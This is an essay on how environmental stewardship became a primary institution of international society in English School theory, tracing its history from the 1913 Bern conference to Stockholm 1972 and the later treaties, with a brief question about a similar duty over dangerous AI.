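# How environmental stewardship became a deep norm of international society, and whether care over dangerous AI could become one

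## What primary institutions are and how a new one is recognised

In the study of international relations, environmental stewardship means the accepted duty of states to care for the global environment, both individually and together. In 1972, at the first United Nations conference on the environment, in Stockholm, governments declared that protecting the environment was a duty of every government. Hundreds of treaties followed. Some scholars now argue that this duty has become a deep norm of relations among states, like sovereignty or diplomacy, though not necessarily as old or as strong. Such norms seldom form. Whether states could come to accept a similar duty of care over dangerous artificial intelligence depends partly on what happened in the environmental case, and judging that case requires a definition of a deep norm.

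### A society of states

The vocabulary comes from the English School, a tradition in international relations that studies the rules, practices and values states share without a world government. It grew out of the British Committee, a long series of meetings between diplomats and academics from several disciplines. Barry Buzan, one of the school's leading theorists, has pointed out the irony that most of the money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American organisation.

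The English School starts from the idea that states can form a society even though no ruler stands above them. States that merely interact, through war or trade, make up an international system. They become an international society once they accept common rules and institutions. The school also describes a world society, formed by individuals, movements, firms and other non-state actors. Robert Falkner's *Environmentalism and Global International Society* focuses mainly on how these two societies interact. Falkner uses the term "norm transfer" for the passage of a value from world society into the accepted duties of states. He treats environmental stewardship as an important case because campaigners and scientists held the value long before governments did.

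Members of the school disagree about how much a society of states can agree on. Pluralists see it as a way for states that differ about most things to coexist. Solidarists think states can also cooperate on substantial shared values, usually citing human rights as the example.

Other schools would describe the same environmental treaties differently. On Falkner's account, realists expect states to pursue environmental aims when these serve the national interest, and don't believe this alters the structure of world politics. They think only an ecological catastrophe on the scale of an asteroid strike would force states to put their rivalries aside. Liberals give ideas more weight, but think they influence what states do without changing the identity of the state. The English School makes the stronger claim that a new norm can change what it means to be a legitimate state, and a long list of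 treaties is not enough to establish that.

### Primary and secondary institutions

Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, distinguishes two meanings of "institution". A primary institution is a durable practice that grew out of shared values over time and helps define what a legitimate state is and how states should act. A secondary institution is a treaty, organisation or regime (a set of agreed rules on a particular issue) that states design to put primary institutions into practice.

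Diplomacy and the United Nations illustrate the difference between primary and secondary institutions. Nobody designed diplomacy. Rulers exchanged messengers long before sovereign states existed, and over the centuries the practice acquired conferences, a professional language, and settled expectations about who may speak for whom. The United Nations has a founding date, a charter, members and a budget. If governments dissolved it, they would still send ambassadors and would quite likely call a conference to discuss a replacement. But the United Nations could not function if governments stopped recognising one another's envoys. The two levels seldom match one to one. Buzan notes that the General Assembly reflects sovereignty and self-determination as well as diplomacy.

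Buzan uses an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain how primary institutions last. A banknote has value only because people accept it as money, and each time someone spends one, they slightly reinforce that acceptance. Sovereignty and diplomacy likewise last because states keep using them, so states can abandon them.

### Buzan's definition

Buzan defines primary institutions as durable and recognised patterns of shared practice that express values held in common by the members of the society. A habit with no value behind it does not qualify, nor does a value that nobody acts on. Non-state actors may also accept the practice, but it exists mainly among states.

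The practice must also be constitutive, meaning that it helps define both the players and the rules of the game. The usual comparison is with chess, where the rules make a piece of carved wood into a bishop and fix how it moves. Buzan finds the comparison useful up to a point, but states, unlike chess pieces, are also players and can reinterpret the rules as they play. Sovereignty, for example, has kept its name and central place for centuries while states have repeatedly renegotiated what it permits them to do.

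This is the hardest part of the definition to apply, and Buzan concedes there is "endless scope for dispute" over how far newcomers such as the market or human rights have changed the game or its players. A loose reading would admit almost anything that influences governments, while a strict one would leave little besides sovereignty and territoriality, which together make the modern state. Buzan also considered dividing primary institutions into a deeper constitutive layer and a shallower regulatory one, but decided this was probably not useful because practices that look procedural, such as trade and war, have also reshaped states. For the environment, the question is whether care for it has become part of what a state is for or is one more item on a government's agenda.

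Finally, primary institutions have a life cycle, in which they rise, evolve and decline over a span that is "long by the standards of a human lifetime". Buzan distinguishes changes *in* an institution from changes *of* institutions. The reworking of sovereignty over the past two centuries is a change in an institution, and perhaps a sign of vigour. The end of colonialism, once a legitimate way for states to deal with other peoples, is a change of institutions. War is somewhere in between, because states still fight but have fewer lawful grounds for doing so. This long life cycle makes a young candidate hard to assess. Buzan published his definition 32 years after the Stockholm conference, and one can only forecast whether a norm that young will last.

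### Where stewardship appears in the 2004 table

Buzan nonetheless included environmental stewardship in his table of contemporary institutions. The table divides primary institutions into master institutions, which stand alone, and derivative institutions, which a master institution contains or generates. It lists examples of secondary institutions alongside them.

| Master institution | Derivative institutions | Examples of secondary institutions |
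|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Non-intervention; international law | UN General Assembly; International Court of Justice; International Criminal Court; most regimes |
| Territoriality | Boundaries | Some peacekeeping operations |
| Diplomacy | Bilateralism; multilateralism | Embassies; United Nations; conferences; most intergovernmental organisations |
| Great power management | Alliances; war; balance of power | NATO; UN Security Council |
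| Equality of people | Human rights; humanitarian intervention | UN refugee agency |
| Market | Trade liberalisation; financial liberalisation; hegemonic stability | World Trade Organization; International Monetary Fund; World Bank |
| Nationalism | Self-determination; popular sovereignty; democracy | Some peacekeeping operations |
| Environmental stewardship | Species survival; climate stability | Endangered species convention (CITES); UN climate convention; Kyoto Protocol; Montreal Protocol |

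Great power management, in the fourth row, is the practice by which the strongest states claim special rights and accept special duties for keeping order. Buzan places the balance of power under it, reversing the order he gave three pages earlier in a table of master and derivative institutions drawn mostly from older writers. That earlier table has no environmental entry. He said openly that the arrangement was provisional and offered it to start a discussion.

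Buzan's case for the last row, environmental stewardship, is brief. Robert Jackson, another English School writer, had described care for the planet as a fourth area of responsibility for states, after the national, the international and the humanitarian. Earlier members of the school had said little about it, in part, Buzan thought, because the issue was less prominent in their day. He also suggested that stewardship might already be generating derivative institutions, such as a right to survival for all species, and that it could suit a pluralist society up to a point or grow into a solidarist project. He included stewardship in the 2004 table as a judgement, without testing it against the three parts of his own definition, and the supporting argument came later.

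### No agreed list

The English School has no agreed list of primary institutions and no agreed criteria for drawing one up. Friedner Parrat (2024), in *Change in international order*, states that no generally accepted definition exists. Wilson (2012), in *The English School meets the Chicago School*, compared the lists then in print and found that they ranged from three entries to 26, and that the school's classic writers agreed only on diplomacy.

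Scholars disagree even about which institutions are central. Hedley Bull, whose *The Anarchical Society* (1977) is probably the school's best-known book, named five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. He thought the balance of power was the most fundamental. In 2004, Kalevi Holsti used explicit criteria for an institution: a patterned practice, a coherent set of ideas that explains the need for it, and rules or norms that prescribe conduct. He excluded the balance of power because he found no settled pattern in how states had behaved. They had balanced against the strong, joined them, or retreated into isolation about equally often. In one of his last works, Bull replaced war on his list with international organisations, without giving a reason.

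Wilson argues that scholars invent their definitions without reference to the language of the people who conduct foreign policy, so tighter wording will never make their lists agree. Among other things, he doubts that one can include stewardship and exclude sustainable development. He proposes interviewing diplomats and building the concept up from what they report. Basu Mellish (2023), in *Returning to Hedley Bull*, prefers to define the primary institutions as the minimum that international order needs.

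A third approach is to count references to each institution in official texts. Schouenborg and Taeuber (2020), in *A quantitative approach to studying hierarchies of primary institutions in international society*, searched 216 disarmament resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed between 1989 and 1998 for words standing for each institution. Great power management, diplomacy and international law came out far ahead. But Schouenborg and Taeuber had coded the word "nuclear" as a reference to great power management, because the recognised nuclear powers hold the permanent seats on the Security Council. They acknowledge that this choice strongly affected the result, as one would expect in resolutions about disarmament. Counting still depends on the scholar's judgement about which words stand for which institution.

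Schouenborg and Taeuber took their list from one that Buzan published in 2014. In 2004 Buzan had placed environmental stewardship among the master institutions, alongside sovereignty and diplomacy, but his 2014 list puts it with democracy and human rights in a group of "emerging/contested" institutions.

### Four tests

A fuller argument came from Falkner and Buzan (2017), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution*, who concluded that stewardship is likely to be durable. They followed it along four lines: its effect on the normative order of international society, the secondary institutions that states created around it, the ways it became embedded in the constitution and behaviour of states, and its interaction with the other primary institutions. Falkner's later book builds on the same framework. Restated as conditions, the four lines give a usable set of tests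 for any candidate:

1. States generally accept the value.
2. States have built secondary institutions around it.
3. The value has entered into the make-up of states and into their conduct.
4. It has changed how states understand and practise other primary institutions.

A value is generally accepted only if it is held widely across international society. One that matters to voters in a few rich democracies is still a domestic value, even if their governments promote it abroad. Friedner Parrat therefore follows the English School scholar Cornelia Navari in requiring that the justification for a practice be genuinely international. Governments often endorse a norm for show, and sceptics conclude that declarations count for nothing. Schouenborg and Taeuber reply that arguing for a norm is itself a form of action, because people who promote a different idea can, if they succeed, change what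 international society accepts. But on Holsti's account, it no longer makes sense to speak of an institution when practice diverges too far from the professed idea.

Secondary institutions are the easiest evidence to find, since treaties have dates and signatories, but they are also the easiest to overrate. A treaty shows that states thought a matter worth organising, but it does not by itself show that the duty behind it helps define a legitimate state.

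Embedding refers to that deeper effect, and most of the evidence for it is found inside states, in their ministries, statutes and budgets. Excuses are also evidence, because a government that breaks a rule and then pleads special circumstances has accepted that the rule applies to it. This test keeps the constitutive part of Buzan's definition and has the same difficulty, since no one has established how much embedding is enough.

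Nationalism is the clearest example of one institution changing others. Buzan, drawing on the English School writer James Mayall, writes that it fused with sovereignty during the nineteenth century and altered it. National self-determination displaced dynastic inheritance as the source of political legitimacy, made territory sacred, and limited the purposes for which states could rightfully go to war. A norm that leaves sovereignty, the market and great power management unchanged is probably not a deep one. Buzan regards this kind of friction between institutions as a main reason international society evolves. Existing institutions also change new norms, and Falkner devotes part of his book to how environmentalism changed through its contact with the society of states.

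He describes stewardship as having a stable core surrounded by ideas that can change. The core is an awareness that human activity threatens the health of the planet, together with an ethic of care that makes protecting the planet a responsibility of states. People disagree about whether nature matters for its own sake or for ours, and about whether protecting it calls for reforming the international system or for something more radical. This matters for the tests because people can disagree on these questions and still generally accept the core.

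One can ask the same four questions about technology stewardship, meaning a possible duty of states to keep dangerous technology from harming others or humanity. Someone would need to state the core of this duty before anyone could say whether states accept it.

### How institutions rise and decay

The four tests measure how deep a norm is at a given moment, whereas Friedner Parrat offers something closer to a timeline. She derives it from her definition of a primary institution as a practice that states keep reproducing, tied to the norms, beliefs and expectations they use to justify it.

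A primary institution begins when people combine a practice with ideas about what the practice is, who may carry it out and how. It exists once states acknowledge this combination internationally, through their conduct and the words of their representatives. The definition requires only these two steps, though in the modern world states are also likely to organise the institution formally, by writing it into a treaty or charter and setting up an administration for it.

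A primary institution begins to decline when states withdraw their consent. They stop carrying out the practice and defending it, or start to argue against it. The treaty or organisation then becomes obsolete, though it may linger for years because formal agreements are hard to reopen. Even then, governments can continue the practice, but they justify it case by case, perhaps under another name, and it no longer orders relations among them. Friedner Parrat traces this sequence in colonial trusteeship, the supposed duty of "civilised" powers to rule other peoples for their own good. She does not present the sequence as a law, and expects its timing to vary between institutions.

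On formal organisation, she suggests that the signing of a major treaty may mark a norm's peak rather than show that it is in good health, for two reasons. States sometimes write a norm down because they suspect it will weaken and want to lock it in. A written text also fixes expectations while practice keeps changing, until the two no longer match. For example, the UN Security Council reserves its permanent seats for five powers, but Germany, Japan, India and Brazil also help manage international order through the G7 or bilateral deals. She offers both reasons as possibilities, and one historical case cannot show how common either is.

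The model also helps interpret a state's withdrawal from a treaty. Friedner Parrat expects states that turn against a primary institution to contest it within any treaty or organisation attached to it, and to argue more about the organisation than about the principle behind it. An exit from an environmental treaty is therefore ambiguous. A government that leaves over the costs but still says it has a duty to protect the environment may be rejecting only the treaty, which is a secondary institution. If it denies having any such duty, and acts accordingly, it has withdrawn consent from the primary institution. The primary institution fails when enough states do the same, though the model doesn't specify how many.

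## From failed proposals to the Stockholm declaration, 1913 to 1972

Governments first met to discuss protecting nature worldwide in November 1913, in Bern. They agreed to create a commission, but it never started work. The League of Nations later handled a few environmental questions as a minor part of its business, and the founders of the United Nations left the subject out of their Charter. Governments changed their attitude only in the 1960s, and by 1972 most were willing to declare environmental protection a duty of every state.

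### The commission of 1913

The Bern conference was largely the work of Paul Sarasin, a zoologist from Basel. Kley (2007), in *Die Weltnaturschutzkonferenz 1913 in Bern*, traces Sarasin's concern to expeditions to Ceylon and Celebes (now Sri Lanka and Sulawesi), which convinced him that the greed of white men was destroying nature. In August 1910 Sarasin told a congress of zoologists in Graz that explorers had finished discovering the Earth and that industry was now plundering it. Hunters were wiping out the animals on Spitsbergen, and European fashion was causing an enormous slaughter of birds. He wanted an international commission to press governments for protection "from pole to pole". He also counted indigenous peoples among the natural monuments worth saving, and proposed closed reservations that he did not think they should be free to leave.

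The congress set up a provisional committee. According to Dodis, the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents, this committee asked the Swiss government in June 1911 to approach other states. The government agreed but delayed because it first wanted an achievement of its own to point to, a national park in the Lower Engadine valley. Parliament approved the park in 1914. Seventeen states eventually sent 32 delegates to Bern. Britain, France, Germany and Russia took part, and the only non-European participants were the United States and Argentina. Sarasin read out a long memorandum condemning, among other things, the explosive harpoon, which he thought had turned whaling into mindless mechanical extermination.

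The delegates founded a consultative commission for the international protection of nature. All 17 states joined it, but according to Dodis, the First World War and its aftermath kept it from ever starting work. Falkner dated the first international environmental body to 1913 in an interview with E-International Relations (2021), which is correct only as the date of its founding. Even a working commission could only have given advice, and none of the 17 governments had accepted a duty to protect anything.

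### The League of Nations and the UN Charter

Between the wars, nature protection was mainly the work of private societies. De Bont (2021), in *Nature's Diplomats*, describes a movement with so little money that it could rarely afford paid staff. Its members kept in touch through letters, conferences and dinner parties. They founded an international committee for birds in 1922, a society to save the European bison in 1923 and a documentation office in 1928. At a congress banquet in Paris in 1931, the Polish zoologist Michał Siedlecki toasted international action and said that nature protection rested on a science without borders or national egoism. Siedlecki and his colleagues behaved like diplomats for nature, though only a few people in the movement were professional diplomats.

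The League took up oil pollution, whaling and the preservation of natural beauty from the 1920s onwards, though these subjects stayed marginal. Talks on whaling led to a convention in the 1930s and, in 1946, to the International Whaling Commission. Whaling nations dominated the commission and did not want to lose control over their industries' profits. In 1934, after a campaign by several civil society organisations, the British government asked the League to deal with the oil ships discharged at sea. League officials worked hard on a convention. It set the shipping industry against people who wanted to protect coasts and wildlife, and the attempt failed.

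Aloni, in *The League of Nations and the Protection of the Environment*, accepts that the League failed in many of these efforts but thinks historians should not dismiss the period, because the League's bureaucratic routine kept the discussions going from year to year and gave them a place in international law. If Aloni is right, the lawyers of the 1970s had earlier work to build on, although the diplomats had little or nothing.

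The UN's founders had other priorities in 1945. In *China and the UN Climate Regime*, an English School study of responsibility for the climate, Kopra (2018) notes that the UN Charter does not address the environment. In 1948 the old conservation networks came together in a semi-governmental body, the International Union for the Protection of Nature, now the IUCN. De Bont describes these networks' relations with the UN as ambiguous at best, as they had been with the League.

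### Why governments did not respond

Falkner attributes these failures to the movement's continuing lack of mass support across the industrialised world. Campaigners and scientists often lobbied governments after 1900, but they spoke for few voters, so a minister could ignore Sarasin or Siedlecki without electoral risk. De Bont's account of small committees and dinner parties fits this explanation well. So does the 1913 proposal to confine indigenous peoples, which could hardly have won support outside a narrow circle of Europeans.

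There are other possible explanations. The war stopped Sarasin's commission from meeting, but it does not explain why governments were indifferent in the 1920s, when they could have revived it. Whaling and shipping companies had profits to defend, which probably explains much of the failure in those two cases. This is compatible with Falkner's answer, because the companies faced little organised opposition. Too few people may also have been able to picture a global environment. De Bont links the spread of that idea to space travel and the computerised surveillance of the Cold War. Sarasin had thought in global terms as early as 1910, but he had no photographs of the whole Earth or worldwide measurements to show anyone.

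Mass support, monitoring technology and the idea of a global environment all arrived at about the same time, so this history alone is not enough to separate their effects. Mass support is still the most convincing explanation for why governments changed course, because one can trace how it reached them. De Bont does credit the older conservationists with many of the movement's working tools, including red lists of threatened species and the classification of protected areas, and with lasting standards for which kinds of nature deserved protection.

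### From elite concern to mass movement

Conservationists founded the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, and in 1962 the American biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, about the damage pesticides do. Historians often begin the story of modern environmentalism with these two events. In Falkner's account, environmentalism grew in the 1960s from an elite concern into a mass movement that could affect elections. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, the leading industrialised countries responded by making environmental protection a comprehensive duty of the state at home.

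States had long created parks and regulated hunting, but as separate matters. Now they accepted a comprehensive responsibility for air, water, soil and wildlife, and gave it to permanent agencies. Sweden opened the world's first Environmental Protection Agency on 1 July 1967. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and the United States had its own Environmental Protection Agency by the end of 1970. Environment ministries then multiplied around the world.

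Sweden is the best-documented case of how public alarm turned into foreign policy, thanks to the historians Sverker Sörlin and Eric Paglia. According to Sörlin and Paglia (2024), in *The Swedish UN Initiative*, Carson's book made a powerful impact when it came out in Swedish in 1963. Swedes also learned that mercury, which some pesticides contained, was building up in fish and birds and perhaps in people. Then, in October 1967, two scientists took their findings straight to the public. One of them, the biochemist Hans Palmstierna, published *Plunder, Famine, Poisoning*, a short, angry bestseller that study circles across the country discussed.

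The other scientist was Svante Odén, a soil chemist who ran a European network of stations that measured the chemistry of rain and snow. He concluded from twenty years of its data that acid rain was spreading and getting worse, and he blamed sulphur dioxide from coal and oil burned in Britain and on the continent. He published this first in the culture section of Sweden's largest daily newspaper, on 24 October, rather than in a scientific journal, and wrote of "an insidious chemical warfare among the nations of Europe". The foreign press picked up the story within days. The Swedish government took the matter to the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrialised countries, and got a lukewarm response.

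### Sweden's proposal at the United Nations

The idea of a UN conference on the environment came from Inga Thorsson, a Swedish politician who had recently become head of the UN's social development division. In 1967 the UN was considering a fourth conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Thorsson suggested to Philippe de Seynes, a UN under-secretary-general, that it hold a conference on the human environment instead. De Seynes did not much want another nuclear conference and liked the idea. Alva Myrdal, the influential head of Sweden's UN delegation, backed the proposal and left the diplomats in New York to work out the details.

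Sverker Åström, Sweden's UN ambassador, devised the strategy. He thought governments had been too slow to recognise the problem, and he was confident from the public mood at home that Swedish politicians would support him. On 13 December 1967 his deputy, Börje Billner, put the proposal before the General Assembly in a short statement. Åström and his staff spent the next year winning over other delegations, some of them sceptical. Åström and his staff knew little about the environment, so Palmstierna, who had by then joined the new environmental agency, wrote the scientific case for them. Åström addressed the Assembly on 3 December 1968, in the first speech there to mention climate change. The Assembly then unanimously adopted Resolution 2398 to convene the conference.

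Historians disagree about how much acid rain influenced Sweden's proposal. John McCormick, in a history of the environmental movement, suggested that damage to Swedish lakes and fish helped motivate it. Lars-Göran Engfeldt, a Swedish diplomat who worked on the preparations, later disputed a direct link after reading the foreign ministry's files. Sörlin and Paglia take a middle position, that the Swedish mission regarded acid rain as a catalyst but Åström left it out of his speech because the science was still uncertain in 1968.

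### How norm transfer works

In Falkner's account, the transfer of the environmental norm from world society to states went through four steps:

1. Campaigners and scientists create a broad social demand, in this case for limits on the ecological damage that industry was causing.
2. Governments that face this demand accept a general duty to meet it at home, and pass laws and set up agencies.
3. Powerful states that have accepted the duty at home champion it abroad.
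4. States collectively declare it a duty of all states.

The second step matters because it changes what a government can credibly ask of others. The Swiss government seems to have understood this before 1914, when it delayed the Bern conference for the sake of a national park. A state with an environmental agency also has officials to send to a conference and rules to recommend. Åström, for example, relied on Sweden's agency for his scientific arguments.

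The Swedish evidence supports the first two steps, though the demand did not come from the public alone. Two experts, Odén and Palmstierna, used a newspaper and a paperback to reach a mass audience. Unlike in Sarasin's day, such an audience existed and politicians paid attention to it.

The third step is less clear. Falkner credits leading powers such as the United States with critical leadership, but Sweden, which started the process and largely ran it for two years, was not a great power. The American contributions that Sörlin and Paglia describe are mainly scientific. Carroll Wilson, a management professor at MIT, organised two workshops to prepare for the conference. The second, held outside Stockholm in 1971, brought together 30 atmospheric scientists from 14 countries to assess human influence on the climate. Sörlin and Paglia set out to tell the story from Stockholm, so they may well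 underrate what American diplomats did. Still, their evidence suggests that a small state can propose a norm, and that it may need powerful states to support the norm, or at least not obstruct it, more than it needs them to initiate it.

In much of the world, the fourth step also came before the second. Many developing countries had weak links, or none, between government and environmental researchers. Åström and Engfeldt arranged for the UN to ask every participating state for a national report on its environment, and the instructions forced governments to consult their own scientists. Sweden distributed its own reports through its embassies as models, and in some cases sent scientists to help with drafting. More than 80 countries produced reports. In some of these countries, the conference came before any strong domestic demand for environmental protection, and preparing for the conference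 helped to create domestic environmental institutions.

### The quarrel over development

The preparations nearly went wrong over economic growth. Many developing countries had only recently won independence and, as Kopra puts it, regarded their sovereignty as non-negotiable. They suspected that rich, already industrialised countries would use the environment as a pretext for holding them back. Researchers at MIT made matters worse because they were then building the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. Brazil was especially outspoken. In 1970 Sweden sent a systems analyst, Lars Ingelstam, to help with Brazil's national report and to persuade its officials that environmental cooperation was compatible with development.

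The choice of a secretary-general helped more. Åström arranged for Olof Palme, Sweden's prime minister, to ask Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, for Maurice Strong to fill the post. Strong had been an energy executive and then head of Canada's development agency, so he could talk to developing countries about growth without seeming hostile to it. He travelled widely to win them over. In 1971 he and the British economist Barbara Ward gathered leading development economists in the small Swiss town of Founex for a seminar on how to reconcile growth with environmental protection. Sörlin and Paglia, in *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, call the seminar and its report a watershed because they anticipated the idea of sustainable development. Brazil kept criticising the conference, but the boycott that some Swedish officials had feared did not happen.

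Strong reduced the suspicion but did not remove it. The American biologist Barry Commoner called the environment "the world's most dangerous political issue" because four years of preparation had exposed a split between rich and poor countries.

### The conference and China's part in it

The UN Conference on the Human Environment opened on 5 June 1972, with more than 1,200 delegates from 113 countries. The Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away because of a dispute at the UN over whether East Germany could take part. Soviet scientists were nonetheless cooperating with Swedish ones on Baltic pollution at the time.

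World society had a large presence at Stockholm. More than 400 non-governmental organisations came, many to attend a parallel Environment Forum that the Swedish government had helped arrange. Ward and the anthropologist Margaret Mead presented the Forum's views to the official conference. Several thousand young activists camped at a disused airfield outside the city. Their causes included indigenous rights and opposition to the Vietnam War.

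Palme blamed industrialised countries for most of the environmental damage to date and accused the United States of "ecocide" in Vietnam. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister and the only foreign leader to attend, gave the best-remembered speech. She complained that the rich looked down on the poverty of countries like hers while warning them against the methods the rich had used to escape it. "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" she asked.

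The declaration caused the most trouble. A working group of governments began drafting it in May 1971 and largely agreed on the text by early 1972. The People's Republic of China had taken over China's seat at the UN only in late 1971, and Stockholm was its first UN conference. Its delegation reopened the text, objecting in particular to the wording on population and on weapons of mass destruction. The Swedish lawyer Hans Blix and others negotiated until the last hours of 16 June, when the conference adopted the declaration by acclamation without China taking part.

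Yet Chinese diplomats had helped to write it. Kopra credits them with important contributions to three paragraphs of the preamble, including the link between the environment and economic development and the general obligation of all governments to protect the environment. Falkner's argument rests mainly on the sentence stating this obligation, in the second paragraph. Kopra attributes China's refusal to sign to the lack of strong socialist statements in the text, while Sörlin and Paglia mention only the disputed wording. The two explanations may overlap, and neither suggests that China objected to the duty itself.

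### Principle 21

The declaration has a preamble and 26 principles. The most important for international law is Principle 21. It gives states "the sovereign right to exploit their own resources pursuant to their own environmental policies", in accordance with the UN Charter and international law. It also makes them responsible for preventing activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing "damage to the environment of other States" or of areas outside any state's jurisdiction.

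Developing countries needed the first half. Åström had privately seen national sovereignty as an obstacle to dealing with environmental threats, but the conference he initiated reaffirmed it. The second half limits that sovereignty. A state has to answer for activities under its jurisdiction as well as for its own acts, so it cannot excuse a factory's pollution because the factory is private. It must also take care not to damage places that belong to nobody, such as the high seas, where there is no injured neighbour to complain.

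Principle 21 sets no threshold for how much damage counts and no procedure for deciding who caused it. It also does not stop a state from ruining its own forests and rivers, provided the damage stays within its borders. The preamble contains a broader duty of care that covers what happens at home, but this duty has little detail and is less definite than Principle 21's duty not to harm others.

Lawyers have criticised the emphasis on states. *In Countless Ways and on an Unprecedented Scale*, a reflection on the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, calls the conference a transformative moment for international law but lists the exclusive focus on states among its major omissions. It argues that this and another omission kept international law from valuing the environment's integrity in its own right. The focus on states is less surprising from an English School point of view, because a primary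 institution exists mainly among states, and a declaration that addressed everyone equally might have bound governments less.

In February 1974 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed the Nordic Environmental Protection Convention, the first international agreement to apply Principle 21. They hoped eventually to extend the idea to the countries that were sending them acid rain.

### The UN Environment Programme

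The conference also adopted an action plan with 109 recommendations, 23 of them about environmental monitoring. Carrying out the plan required an organisation, so on 15 December 1972 the General Assembly established the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) through Resolution 2997, with Strong as its first executive director.

The Assembly gave developing countries a majority on UNEP's governing council. Africa received 16 of the 58 seats, Asia 13, Latin America 10, Eastern Europe 6, and Western Europe and other states 13. The Eastern European seats were open to the Soviet bloc, which had boycotted the conference. Developing countries also wanted to host the headquarters. The United States preferred Vienna, and others had proposed cities such as Geneva, London and New Delhi, but Kenya's diplomats won the vote for Nairobi. UNEP became the first UN body headquartered in the Southern Hemisphere.

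These arrangements gave governments that distrusted the environmental agenda a large say in running it. They also show that the strongest state did not simply dictate the outcome, which is another reason not to give great powers too much weight in explaining how states adopted the norm.

### Whether Stockholm was a constitutional moment

Falkner calls Stockholm the equivalent of a "constitutional moment" in the greening of international society, meaning that states adopted environmental stewardship there as a fundamental norm, although they disagreed about how to interpret it. No earlier conference had produced a collective commitment to protect the environment both at home and worldwide. IDDRI, a French policy institute, similarly says the conference had a structural effect through the declaration, the action plan and UNEP.

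An obvious difficulty with calling Stockholm a "constitutional moment" is that two of the five permanent members of the Security Council had no part in adopting the declaration. The Soviet Union was absent and China stood aside. The text is also less focused on the environment than the phrase suggests. Sörlin and Paglia find that it put development and the sovereignty of states ahead of environmental concerns. Governments accepted a duty to protect the environment, but the same document gave them strong reasons to limit what they did to fulfil it.

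Falkner's own dating has also shifted. Falkner (2012) argued in *Global environmentalism and the greening of international society* that a primary institution of environmental responsibility "is emerging". His 2021 book places states' adoption of that institution in the 1970s, about forty years before the 2012 paper. In his interview of 2021, he described the change as fairly slow and shallow, and said his argument was "heavily qualified" by how often states break environmental obligations without serious penalty.

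These statements are compatible if the constitutional moment is a judgement made in hindsight. In late 1972 states had a declaration, an action plan and an organisation that had not yet opened its offices. By Friedner Parrat's definition, a primary institution exists once states acknowledge it through their conduct as well as their words, and so far they had offered mostly words. If governments had then ignored the declaration, historians would now rank Stockholm with Bern. Falkner's phrase is reasonable if it means that Stockholm produced the founding text that states later returned to, but it is too strong if it means that they had already changed their idea of what a state is for.

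In *The Stockholm Story*, the opening chapter of their book, Sörlin and Paglia call the conference "the seminal moment" in the evolution of global environmental governance, but place it within a process that began several decades earlier and is still going on. The data behind Odén's article came from a network that Swedish scientists started in the late 1940s. In the 1950s the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby helped to expand it internationally and made Stockholm a centre for atmospheric chemistry. His student Bert Bolin later led Sweden's study of acid rain for the conference and became the first chairman of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Sörlin and Paglia attribute Sweden's lead to such long-standing strengths, as well as to strong popular movements, widespread social trust and the high status of research.

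The two accounts differ mainly in what they explain. Falkner explains why governments in general became receptive, which he attributes to mass politics. Sörlin and Paglia explain the timing and form of the conference, which they attribute to a small group of well-placed people who knew both science and the UN's procedures. Their evidence comes partly from the memoirs and interviews of Swedish diplomats, who had good reason to remember their own part as decisive. Their account is compatible with Falkner's, since the public mood encouraged Åström himself. He might have had no more success than Sarasin without that mood, but a UN conference on the environment might also have come later or taken a different form without him and Thorsson.

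### Whether states needed the norm to keep order

Falkner also argues that when states accepted stewardship, they took on a new social purpose that people outside government had pressed on them. They did not do so, at least initially, to stabilise the balance of power or to prevent international order from collapsing. He connects this to a problem at home, where citizens were beginning to doubt that the nation-state could protect their well-being. This would make environmental stewardship unusual, because many older institutions, such as diplomacy and the balance of power, help states live alongside one another.

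Most of the evidence from 1967 to 1972 supports him. Palmstierna wrote about pollution, poverty and the survival of civilisation, and Thorsson wanted a conference on the human environment, not a peace settlement. The Cold War affected who came to Stockholm, but it was not the reason for holding the conference. At Stockholm, governments adopted much of the environmentalists' cause and kept their sovereignty. Hedley Bull had expected a different outcome, because he saw environmentalism as a force hostile to states that would make the states system obsolete if it succeeded.

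Principle 21 fits the claim less well. Pollution that crosses a border causes disputes between states, and even a pluralist, who expects little more from states than coexistence, would want a rule against damaging one's neighbours. Odén compared acid rain to warfare, and the Swedish government had a clear national interest in getting Britain and its other neighbours to burn cleaner fuel. Falkner's claim therefore holds for the broad duty to care for the global environment, which no state needed for its security in 1972. The duty not to harm others also served states that wanted protection from one another, which gave them an additional reason to support it.

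## How the environmental duty became universal, 1972 to 1992

At Stockholm, governments declared a duty to protect the environment but hardly agreed on what they should give up for it. Developing countries had the most doubts. *From Stockholm to Rio* (Robertua and Bainus, 2018), an English School account of the period, reports that Brazil's representative called industrial pollution a rich man's problem. The Ivory Coast's representative blamed his country's poverty and environmental damage on exploitation by developed countries. Twenty years later, nearly every state accepted the duty in writing. By then governments had redefined it so that it no longer seemed to compete with economic growth, and they had built dozens of treaties around it. One of these, on the ozone layer, achieved far more than the rest.

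### Treaties after Stockholm

Most of the early treaties dealt with one problem each. In March 1973, 21 states signed the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) in Washington. CITES requires permits for trade across borders and bans most commercial trade in the species at greatest risk, but it leaves each state free to decide how to treat its own elephants or parrots. That freedom suited governments protective of their sovereignty, and CITES had more than 100 members by 1992.

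UNEP began work on regional seas in 1974. A year later 16 Mediterranean countries, including Israel and some of its Arab adversaries, adopted a joint plan against pollution. Agreement on the acid rain that had alarmed Sweden took longer. Western and Soviet-bloc states signed a convention in 1979, but it set no targets. Britain stayed out of the 1985 protocol that required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions.

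| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered species trade convention (CITES) | 1973 | 1975 | 21 on the first day |
| Convention on long-range air pollution | 1979 | 1983 | 32 |
| Law of the Sea Convention (partly on marine pollution) | 1982 | 1994 | 157 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1985 | 1988 | 28 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1987 | 1989 | 46 |
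| Basel Convention on hazardous waste | 1989 | 1992 | 53 |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1994 | 165 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1992 | 1993 | 168 |

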